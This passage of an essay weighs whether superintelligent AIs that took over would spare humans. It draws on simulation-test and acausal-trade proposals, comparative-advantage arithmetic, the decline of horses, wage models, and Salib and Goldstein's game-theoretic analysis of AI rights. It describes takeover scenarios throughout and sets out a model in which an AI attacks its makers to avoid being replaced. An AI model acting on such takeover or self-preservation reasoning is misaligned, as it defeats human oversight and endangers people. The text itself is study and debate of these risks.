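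It is less clear whether an AI would still have reason to kill people as a precaution once it had won. Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier than watching clever opponents who are trying to evade surveillance. Another commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

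### Living on with a tiny share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, describes the outcome if it is common for superintelligences to care slightly about humans and people survive the transition. Superintelligences with mature technology would have no use for humans, so they would have no reason to keep people in bad conditions the way farmers keep animals. They could also run humanity's small territory extremely well, because they would already have the knowledge and only matter and energy would be scarce, so people might live better than anyone does now.

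Humans would still have permanently limited resources. By the essay's figure, about four billion galaxies are within reach, and humans would get almost none of them. A person who wanted to become as powerful a mind as the ruling AIs would not have enough matter to do it. After the stars burned out, even humanity's small share would shrink.

The essay assumes that AIs would value humanity's survival about as much as people would value that of an existing octopus civilisation they could preserve safely and with few resources. It also assumes that the AIs could pass this value on to all their successors. A reader objected that the balance is fragile, since AIs would let humans die out if they valued them a little less and would share real power with them if they valued them a little more.

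In reply to another reader, the author made the larger concession that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. "The future of humanity", the essay's subject, would survive this, but nobody alive at the takeover would. The author also thinks that the main danger lies in the transition, and that it could last decades if early AIs were themselves afraid to build something smarter. During that time they would be strong enough to fight people but not to be sure of winning.

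### Whether a more intelligent mind would be kinder

Slight care for humans would be a lucky by-product of a superintelligence's training. A more ambitious hope is that a superintelligence would become moral by thinking. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted Kantian and Humean views of this question. On a Kantian view, some actions are irrational whatever an agent wants, so a mind that reasons better should also act better. If it is irrational to treat people as raw material, a superintelligence should be less likely than a human to do it. On a Humean view, reason only helps an agent get what it already wants, so more intelligence makes an agent with bad aims more effective. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits the Humean view more easily.

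The hope that a superintelligence would spare humans for moral reasons depends on several claims from metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. One is that some moral truths hold for any rational agent. If morality is only a set of attitudes that humans evolved or learned, an AI could understand it perfectly and have no motivation to follow it, as an anthropologist can know the rules of a religion he doesn't practise.

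The AI would also have to discover these truths, which is the easiest part of the argument to believe. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of knowledge and reasoning, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking. But he thought much would still depend on its designers.

Knowing that an act is wrong would also have to give the AI a motive not to do it. Philosophers called internalists think moral judgment always brings some motivation. Even if they are right, the motive might be weak, but a weak motive could be enough if sparing people takes as few resources as Christiano thinks. If they are wrong, the AI needs a separate desire to be moral. Bostrom (2024) makes a similar distinction in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He expects superintelligences to act on self-interested reasons,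 but says that whether they act on moral reasons may depend on whether they have moral motivations of their own.

Finally, letting existing people live would have to be morally right. If it is always wrong to kill innocent people, a moral AI would spare them whatever the consequences. But if the right act is whatever creates the most happiness, an AI that became certain of this might conclude that it ought to kill us, because the 25 billion stars lost in a month's delay could support far more than eight billion happy minds.

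Bostrom considers whether advanced civilisations might converge on the same values, perhaps because of their AI advisers and their ability to redesign themselves. He doesn't think humanity's failure to converge so far is strong evidence against this, since technology is about to change conditions so much. But he asks why humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding moral truths than the average advanced mind. If they aren't, the shared values might not be ones people hold now. He also raises the possibility that civilisations converge for reasons unrelated to truth, with nearly all of those that fail to control their AI ending up with the same wrong goals.

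### A judge the AI cannot see

An AI might also spare people out of caution, because there may be stronger agents beyond Earth. It would have little to fear from the people themselves. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that humans couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

Bostrom's argument for this starts from three possibilities: the universe may be infinite, there may be other universes, or ours may be a simulation. In any of these cases, there are probably superintelligences, or something like them, far more powerful than anything on Earth, which he calls the "cosmic host". They might care what happens in places they can't reach. They could influence an AI in such a place by predicting what it would do and, depending on the prediction, doing more or less of what it wants in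 the places they control. An AI that understood this would have a selfish reason to act as they would like. If they had agreed on common rules, a new superintelligence would also be better than people at guessing them.

This argument does not imply that the rules protect humans. Bostrom thinks it may be wrong for people to insist on the welfare of their own species above all. He imagines several ways the host might divide influence among its members. One is a vote for every joule of available energy, which would leave humans with almost no influence. If most members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control, and they all had the same goal, they might prefer the next civilisation to lose control of its AI too. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response to Bostrom, objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences want, how aliens reason,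 and whether advanced minds think alike.

### Matolcsi's test

Matolcsi's proposal fills the gap by naming a judge who would want humans to live, namely a human civilisation that succeeded. It works as follows:

1. A civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. These are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world.
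3. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch it. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that it never harms them.
4. If the AI passes, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it fails, it can expect a server to run on at best.
5. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of the simulations. If simulated takeovers outnumber real ones, it should think it probably is.

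Let *q* be the probability, in the AI's view, that it is in such a test. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and loses one planet with probability 1 − *q*. Sparing Earth is the better bet if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/11 (about 9%). An AI could therefore strongly doubt that it is in a test and still choose to spare Earth. If delay means that sparing Earth loses the AI more than one planet's worth of resources, the simulators have to offer more. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to help that they could raise a ten-millionth of their civilisation's resources.

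The AI has to rewrite itself early, before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, because it fails the test if it investigates first. Later, as it spreads through space, it may become confident that nobody is simulating it, but by then the restriction is in place. Bostrom makes the related point that selfish reasons for good behaviour may depend on an uncertainty that disappears as an agent learns more.

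### Who would pay

Matolcsi regards his scheme as basically a form of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans who kept control of their AI give up some planets, and AIs that defeated humans elsewhere spare the humans they defeated. In many versions the parties are in different branches of the world. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some such branch.

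Soares, posting as So8res, had already criticised hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He was answering people who thought an AI might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. They relied on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also determining every accurate prediction of its choice. Two agents who reason this way can cooperate without ever meeting. Soares objected that they cooperate only when they gain by it, and people who have lost everything have nothing to offer. They can't even offer the AI part of a share that it leaves them, because it could just keep the share.

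Matolcsi agrees, and says this is why the compensation has to come from worlds where humans won. In the comments under his post, Soares asked whether those worlds would have enough to offer. A person who is 50% sure that humanity will succeed shouldn't assume that humans win in half of all branches, because the outcome may be almost settled already without people knowing which way. If humans could have won only with 75 lucky quantum coin flips, the winning branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, about one part in 4 × 10²². The winners could offer their entire universe and still have trouble securing one star for the losers.

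Matolcsi replied that the branches could have split earlier. Quantum chance affects which people are born, so a world that split from ours 50 years ago could have different researchers and politicians. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough from that far back. But he said the survivors in those branches would be less related to the people in danger and would have a vast number of other doomed populations to think about. He also expected other AIs to compete for the same deal. For example, an AI elsewhere might offer to use its last two planets for this AI's goal if this AI used one planet for the other AI's goal.

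The winners might also break their promise. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could also reassure its younger self by running simulations in which AIs that ignored humans did well. On this view, humans could bargain only for a share that depended on their original chance of winning, and nobody knows whether that share would keep them alive for an hour or a billion years.

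The proposal is weakest at the moment of takeover, when the AI must take seriously the idea that unseen simulators are judging it, guess correctly what they want, and commit itself permanently, possibly while it is fighting for control. Matolcsi admits that the AI might dismiss the idea as a fantasy, or think of so many possible simulators that humans didn't stand out. He also says the bargain wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win.

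Soares finds a different bargain more plausible, in which an AI stores scans of human brains and sells them to aliens it meets later. He still describes this outcome as the AI killing everyone, and says that people who ask why an AI would kill them are not usually asking about the possibility of sales to aliens.

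## Whether trade would give superintelligences a reason to keep humans alive

An AI that scanned human brains to sell the scans to aliens would need living people only once. If people could keep selling it something it wanted, it would have a selfish reason to keep them alive, even if it didn't care about them or fear an unseen judge. Economists correctly point out that even if a superintelligence could do everything better than people, trading with them could still be worthwhile. But that leaves open whether people would earn enough from the trade to live on.

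### A worked example

The opportunity cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative you give up. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if it is slower at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 1,000 units of research or 100 units of maintenance on its own computers, while a human can produce one unit of either. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance it does, and the human gives up only one.

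Both sides therefore gain if the AI gives the human between 1 and 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance. If it gives 4, a human who spends an hour on maintenance receives 4 units of research instead of the 1 he could have produced. The AI gives up 4 units of research instead of the 10 it would have lost by doing the maintenance itself.

Making the AI more capable doesn't remove this gain. If it became ten times better at both tasks, it would still give up 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance it did. If it became ten times better at research alone, it would give up 100, so it could offer the human up to 100 units of research for a unit of maintenance without being worse off. This is why some people expect human work to become more valuable as AIs improve.

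### What the human has to live on

The same numbers also limit the human's wage. An hour of his work saves the AI a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, so the AI will pay him at most what it could produce in 36 seconds. An eight-hour day is worth at most 4 minutes and 48 seconds of the AI's time. If the food, land and energy that keep him alive for a day could run the AI for longer than that, the AI gains more by taking them and doing the maintenance itself.

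The energy a person needs could by itself outweigh the value of their work to an AI. A human body uses 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. An AI that ran on 3 kilowatts could run for 48 minutes on that energy, while the person, who saves it 36 seconds an hour, would save it only 4.8 minutes in an eight-hour day. The AI would have to use at least 30 kilowatts before the person's work was worth the energy their body uses, and farming and housing take a good deal more. Making the AI better at research wouldn't change this result, because the person would still save it only 36 seconds an hour. Making it ten times better at maintenance as well would cut the saving to 3.6 seconds an hour.

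In his essay on sunlight, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objects to relying on trade. He accepts that comparative advantage is a real and important discovery, but says the theorem assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist and leaves out the fact that labourers have to eat. He adds that a buyer's interest in something doesn't guarantee a good price for it. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one more cheaply from anyone else.

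*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum essay, argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce as much as possible, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on. The essay points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although each has a comparative advantage in something.

Low wages are fatal only to people who need wages to survive. A family that owned a farm could refuse to work for an AI and grow its own food. It would be in danger if the AI expropriated the farm. A family that rented its land could be in danger even if the AI obeyed the law, because an AI that could use the land to run computers might offer the landlord more than any farmer could.

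### The case that human work could stay valuable

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most careful argument for optimism. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs would do better by trading with people than by attacking them. They acknowledge that the plan fails if people have nothing worth buying. People could sell resources for a while, but that trade would end once the AIs had acquired everything they valued more than people did. In the long run, people would need to sell their labor.

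At first, people might be better than AIs at some jobs. Folding laundry has been hard for robots, and the data needed to train AIs for some physical tasks may be hard to collect. AIs trained on human writing might also come to prefer that humans do certain things, as people sometimes prefer handmade goods. Salib and Goldstein don't expect such advantages to last forever, and think AIs will probably become more efficient than humans at every task the AIs value.

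After that, people would depend on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but controlling them would take computing power that it could use to find more primes. It might do better to hire people to maintain the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its computers. Salib and Goldstein build on an argument by the economist Noah Smith, who reasons that AIs will be so good at their most valuable tasks that spending effort on anything else will be very wasteful.

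They point out that an AI isn't short of time the way a busy lawyer is, because it can copy itself and work in parallel. It is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy. People need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would prefer to do the work itself and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of chips could still gain from trade, because people don't need chips. In the worked example, an AI with plenty of power and no spare chips would gain 36 seconds of chip time from every hour of human work, and would give up only food and electricity that it had no better use for.

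Trade could then continue however clever the AI became, as long as the AI was short of something that people use little of and had valuable uses for every extra unit of it. Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich this way. They suggest that greater AI power might even help, because an AI that was short of energy could invent a working fusion reactor and then be short of chips instead.

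The argument is weakest on how long a shortage of chips would last. An AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to build more chip factories and power stations, which would eventually compete with farms for land. The shortage protects people only while the AI can't turn the energy, materials and land they need into chips. The shortage could last decades if chip factories are hard to build, but a superintelligence would presumably be good at building them. Even with abundant energy from fusion, an AI with a growing supply of chips would still want somewhere to put them.

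The number of jobs matters as well. Even if each server room needs a few people, that doesn't create work for eight billion.

### When the AI would stop trading

Salib and Goldstein describe three situations in which their argument fails. The AI's scarcest resource might be one that people need, such as energy. People might be unable to do any of the jobs the AI would like to avoid. Or the AI might be so powerful that it had almost no limits, and therefore no opportunity costs and no need to delegate.

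They also argue that the destruction caused by war gives AIs a reason to cooperate. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. People could make war even more destructive by destroying their own property as they lost.

The example gives humans an even chance of winning, which seems too high. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of everything by fighting. It would accept a peaceful division only if people kept less than about 2%. Two percent of the world could support a lot of people, so even a small ability to do damage might help them. But the AI would agree to this only while people could still do the damage, and each side would have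 to trust the other to keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could win with almost no losses and gained almost nothing from trade.

### What happened to the horses

In 2012 Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* asked where the theory goes wrong for horses. They must have had a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, yet most disappeared.

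Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for the United States:

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1945 | 11.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

Tractors were cheaper and faster than horses and mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, cites a 1943 study which found that using tractors instead of mules for certain jobs in the South cut operating expenses per acre by up to half. From 1948 to 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled about 40% of the fall in the number on farms. Many of the others probably died of old age, and their owners didn't replace them.

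Csorba's report also shows that horses did keep a comparative advantage. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least a day's work. The animals mostly pulled light equipment on small farms, where there was too little work to justify the expense of a tractor. Horses could still do some jobs more cheaply than tractors, but there was too little of this work to support 26 million of them. A horse-drawn planter covered an average of 16 acres a year, compared with 70 for one drawn by a tractor, and about two-thirds of the farms that used the animals did so on fewer than ten days that year.

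The case of horses also makes it harder to rely on AIs and people needing different resources. Tractors don't eat hay, so they never competed with horses for fuel, and by replacing horses they probably made hay cheaper. Horses still lost out, because their pasture had other uses and they took up farmers' time and needed shelter and veterinary care. Similarly, an AI that doesn't need bread might still have a use for the land where wheat is grown.

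*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post, argues that the theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses, so it didn't fail in their case. In Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country can refuse to trade and keep supplying itself, so it trades only if trade makes it better off. Horses never agreed to work for anyone and couldn't leave. The post describes an alternative model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still assign each country the work it was relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted.

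This account of the theory is better than the usual horse argument's, but no more reassuring. A superintelligence that could take whatever it liked would not need to buy anything. It might leave people alone to support themselves, or force them to work if their work was worth more than their upkeep, and the theory of trade doesn't predict which.

The American horse population has since recovered. Kilby puts the low point in the 1950s and reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses for 2003, although official farm counts were much lower because they left out many recreational horses. A survey in 2023 put the number at 6.7 million, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*. The recovery fits Soares's remark that people keep horses because they like them. It gives more support to the hope that AIs might be fond of people than to the hope that they would need human labour.

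### How people differ from horses

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that human labour would still have value once AI reached human level. Many readers objected that engines had replaced horses, and Tabarrok (2025) responded in *What About The Horses?*. Readers of the earlier piece summarised his answer as three differences between horses and people. Engines could replace horses completely, but AIs are not a perfect substitute for people. People become more productive with better machines, which horses can't use. People also own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

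The first difference is doubtful once AIs outperform people at nearly everything, and Csorba's farms suggest that horses could lose most of their work even to an imperfect substitute. The third is about income from property, which could support people even if nobody wanted their labour, provided they could keep it.

The second is the most interesting, because it means that wages depend on a race. Suppose that robots can do any job a human can, and that investors divide their money between robots and other equipment until both earn the same return. In a standard growth model, human wages are then proportional to

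A_h / A_r^(1/3)

where A_h is the productivity of a human worker, A_r is the productivity of a robot, and 1/3 is the usual figure for the share of income that goes to equipment. For wages to stay level, human productivity has to grow a third as fast as robot productivity. If robots improve by 10% a year, people have to improve by about 3.3%. If people manage only 1.5%, their wages fall by about 1.8% a year and halve in under 40 years.

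So wages needn't fall as soon as robots can do every job, and better tools could keep them up for a long time. Horses couldn't keep up with engines because their productivity hardly changed. But the model assumes that land and energy stay plentiful. If AIs bid up the price of food, people could go hungry before their wages fell much. Superintelligences would also probably improve much faster than 10% a year, and it's hard to see what tool would let people improve a third as fast when the AI could use it too.

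### Trade depends on limits

People trade largely because no one can do everything. It takes years to learn surgery or plumbing, and even a surgeon who is also a good plumber has limited time. Raising another worker takes about twenty years, while starting another copy of an AI that has already learned both skills might take twenty minutes.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) argues optimistically that computing power is scarce, so AIs will have to specialise and leave people the jobs that call for judgment and physical presence. This is reasonable for AIs that are worse than people at those jobs. If a superintelligence is better at them, scarce computing power only means that each extra copy of it costs something to run. People would have to do the work for less than a copy costs, and every improvement in chips or software lowers that cost.

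Working with people also takes time and can waste materials. A commenter under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* asks what a toddler would have to charge before you let him cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. You would need to supervise him, wait much longer and perhaps throw the food away, so you might refuse even if he worked for free. In the worked example, an hour of human maintenance saves the AI 36 seconds. If the AI spends 40 seconds explaining the job and checking the result, it loses four seconds overall, even though the human has a comparative advantage when that time is left out.

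Another commenter replies that this is all conjecture, because nobody knows what a superintelligence might do with its time, and that time could be so valuable that even slow and clumsy help would be worth having. That is possible, but it concerns only whether AIs would hire anyone. The first commenter also asks whether the wage would cover a person's living costs, whether there would be enough jobs for everyone now alive, and whether both would stay true. He grants that AIs would probably find some task worth giving to people, but finds it very implausible that such work could support the present population for long.

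### Trading with ants

People who think a superintelligence would ignore human offers often say that we don't trade with ants. They reason that ants are so weak, and have so little, that we can take whatever we want from them. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is wrong.

Grace lists many jobs that ants could do for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, carrying glue into cracks and looking for smoke inside walls. We can't get these services by force, which would only let us kill the ants and keep their crumbs. Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 a day might persuade them to stop foraging and work for us. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70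 grams a day, probably more than the weight of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. So the ants could keep that floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain.

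People and AIs can already talk to each other, so the communication barrier that keeps us from trading with ants wouldn't apply. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace points out that useful bargains don't depend on such ideas. For example, "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a deal with ants.

Grace's argument shows that a large difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade, but ants have two advantages that people would lack. First, ants can do things we can't, whereas a superintelligence could eventually do everything people can. Grace concedes this, and says that people may at some point be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She even wonders whether AIs might learn to communicate with ants and keep trading with them after ending trade with us. Second, ants need very little. A million of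 them can live on the price of a sandwich, while even a few people use far more land and energy than a million ants do.

Grace suggests that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the trouble of killing it. That gives an AI a reason to warn people before it clears their land, and perhaps to pay them to leave peacefully. But their leaving is worth only as much to the AI as the effort of removing them by force, and they would still need somewhere to go.

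People and horses, by contrast, understand each other well enough to plough a field together, but this didn't save the horses once tractors could do it more cheaply.

### Models of wages after automation

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson uses a formal economic model to study how machines affect wages. When machines get better at the jobs they already do, human work in the remaining jobs becomes more valuable, but when they take over a job, they compete with the people who used to do it. In the model, wages rise at first because machines are expensive and do only a few jobs. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

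Korinek and Suh (2024) explore a similar race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into tasks of varying complexity and assume that computers master increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and their wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and computers reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than investment creates new uses for them. A superintelligence in the full sense corresponds to the case where computers reach the limit.

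In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates the work that the economy needs to keep growing from the work that it could grow without. As computing power expands, computers take over everything in the first group, but people may keep some jobs in the second. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them, which is the 36-second ceiling from the worked example, derived for a whole economy. Labour's share of total income falls toward zero, although a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Whether people could live on it would depend on how much AIs were willing to pay for the land and energy that people need.

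We can't tell from current employment figures which of these models is right. Both Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's allow wages to rise for years before they fall, so a healthy job market would be consistent with a later collapse. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew by about 5 million between 1900 and 1915, and someone who looked only at that trend could have concluded that engines were no threat to horses. A fall in hiring in some occupations would also be weak evidence, because ordinary technologies destroy some jobs while creating others. More importantly, today's workers are competing with AIs that still depend on people for many things, so we can learn little from their experience about AIs that wouldn't.

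### A model in which the strong stop trading with the weak

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more unusual model, in which a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which may be people or AIs. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on each other agent's products and the rest on its own. Each wants the largest long-run benefit per round, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back.

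With two agents, A gets a benefit of *a* for every dollar it spends on its own products and *b* for every dollar it spends with B. If A spends a fraction *p* of its money with B, and B spends a fraction *q* of its money with A, then A eventually holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. Its benefit per round is

*q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / (*p* + *q*)

Suppose B spends everything with A. If A also spends everything with B, each ends up with half the money, and A gets *b*/2 per round. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets *a*. So A will buy from B only if *b* is at least 2*a*. The same condition applies to B, so neither buys from the other unless trading at least doubles the benefit per dollar for both.

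Cai and colleagues then add more agents, two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. They assume that any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human, so no trade between the two groups can last. An AI that bought from a human would do better to spend the money on its own products. With no money coming back from the AIs, a human who kept buying from them would eventually run out, so the humans stop buying too. In this model, the superintelligences end up contributing nothing to human welfare.

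The mathematics is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. The model has no separate goods such as research and maintenance, so nobody can have a comparative advantage. It also fixes what each dollar buys, so people can't attract customers by charging less. In a real market, a human who cut his price far enough would offer a better deal at something, and the AI might then buy from him. Cai and colleagues say they plan to add different types of products later. For now, the model is a poor guide to whether trade would stop, though it shows that buying from a much stronger seller can be a mistake if the seller never buys back.

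Even if trade with the AIs stopped, the people in the model would not be badly off. They would keep the money they started with and go on buying from each other, much as they would if the AIs didn't exist. Real people could do the same only if the AIs left them enough land and energy, whereas in the model no one can take those away.

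## Whether law and property would protect people who are no longer needed

Unlike the horses that American farms stopped needing, people own houses, land, pensions and shares in companies. If AIs respected their property rights, people could live on rent and dividends long after anyone wanted to hire them. But the law protecting those rights would then depend on AIs that no longer needed people.

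### Retiring among machines

In a 2009 passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared a future with robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect the locals to want their skills, so they mostly care whether the locals are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves. People wouldn't be at the centre of things, but their "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place to watch from.

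How well the law would protect people depends a lot on whether AIs relied on the same law. If AIs settled their own disputes in one set of courts and human claims in another, they could let the human courts decay and lose nothing. Corrupting a court that enforced both a widow's pension and an AI's contract for electricity would be riskier for them.

Hanson later made the proposal more specific on Overcoming Bias, calling for strong enforcement of retirement contracts and of bequests in which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve old loyalties. He argued that if such contracts became deeply embedded in legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining other contracts and the social order built on them. He was replying to Chalmers, whose ideal was an AI with provably benign values that every system it built would share. Hanson thought enforcing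 contracts would be far easier, though he agreed it might not work in every scenario.

Retirees have some advantages that people might lack in a world run by AIs. Younger people will grow old too, so they also want pensions to be safe. AIs wouldn't age, but newer AIs might overtake them, which could give them a similar reason to protect the outdated. Retirees can also leave a country that turns against them, but leaving wouldn't help if AIs ran every country. Finally, retirees have savings, whereas property law wouldn't help someone who owns nothing when her job disappears, even if AIs obeyed it faithfully.

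### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They start by modelling a world without those rights, in which the law treats an AI as its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expected this would try to prevent it, and because the police and the government would side with the company, it might decide that it had to disable them too.

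In the model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

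A promise never to delete AIs may not be enough to prevent a war between them and humans. Salib and Goldstein model such a right, under which humans still make AIs work for human purposes. AIs would obey only if obedience gave them more than the 1,000 they would get from a war. Humans would want to keep more than 3,000, because they could get that much by leaving obedient AIs alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, humans can keep 3,500 and give AIs 1,500. If it is worth 3,999, no split satisfies both sides. Humans would also have a reason to withdraw the right later, since they give something up to provide it, and AIs would know this.

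If one side broke a peace treaty and won, no court, and perhaps no one on the losing side, would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small contracts, which ordinary courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then make another similar deal. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack, so both do best by keeping the peace.

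They also cite studies of human conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that commerce makes people less violent toward each other. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would treat people, because neither side in these cases could easily have replaced everything the other produced.

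### How patient an AI would have to be

The figure of 1,667 trades is based on valuing a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting, or giving less weight to later gains, would generally just require more trades. That is true for a very patient AI but not for a slightly less patient one.

Let d be the value today of one unit that arrives a round later. Trade that continues forever is then worth

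3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.9999, peace beats attack after 1,824 rounds instead of 1,667. If d is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so peace never beats attack.

How patient the AI must be depends on how long a round lasts. If the two sides trade every day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, it could discount the future by no more than 0.06% a year. The payoffs of 3 and 5,000 are only illustrative, so the exact threshold isn't a prediction about real AIs. But with any payoffs like these, trade stops protecting people if the AI is impatient enough.

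Fear of a human attack has the same effect on an AI as impatience. In the model, even an AI that values the future as much as the present should attack now if it thinks there is more than a 0.06% chance in each round that humans will attack first and leave it with nothing.

Salib and Goldstein also note that their result needs a game without a fixed last round. Suppose both sides know when trade will end, and an attacker keeps what it has already earned. During the last 1,666 rounds, the remaining trade is worth less than 5,000, so each side would rather attack. Since each side expects this, it does better to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the start. An AI that could foresee when human labour would lose its value might be in this position.

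An AI that didn't fear humans wouldn't need to hurry. It could trade with them for as long as they had something to sell and then take what they owned, so its patience wouldn't protect them.

The model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer. In reality, the attacker might seize what the other side had earned, so peace could become less stable as humans grew richer. If humans saved all their earnings and the war left their savings intact, the reward would grow by 3 every round. For an AI with d at 0.9999, endless future trade is worth 30,000, and the reward for attacking would exceed that after 8,334 rounds.

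Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains a stable outcome. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, and the same is true for humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating, but each is better off hunting alone if the other deserts.

How much trust peace requires depends on V, the value of lasting trade. If each side has to choose between peace and attack at the start, peace is the better choice when the chance that the other side also chooses peace is greater than

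1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If V is 10,000, 17% is enough. So trade has to be worth much more than an attack before peace is a safe choice. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more. They also suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still make the AIs work for them. This would be a real sacrifice, so AIs could take it as evidence that people intend to cooperate. People would get no similar evidence about what AIs intend.

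### AIs that could win without much damage

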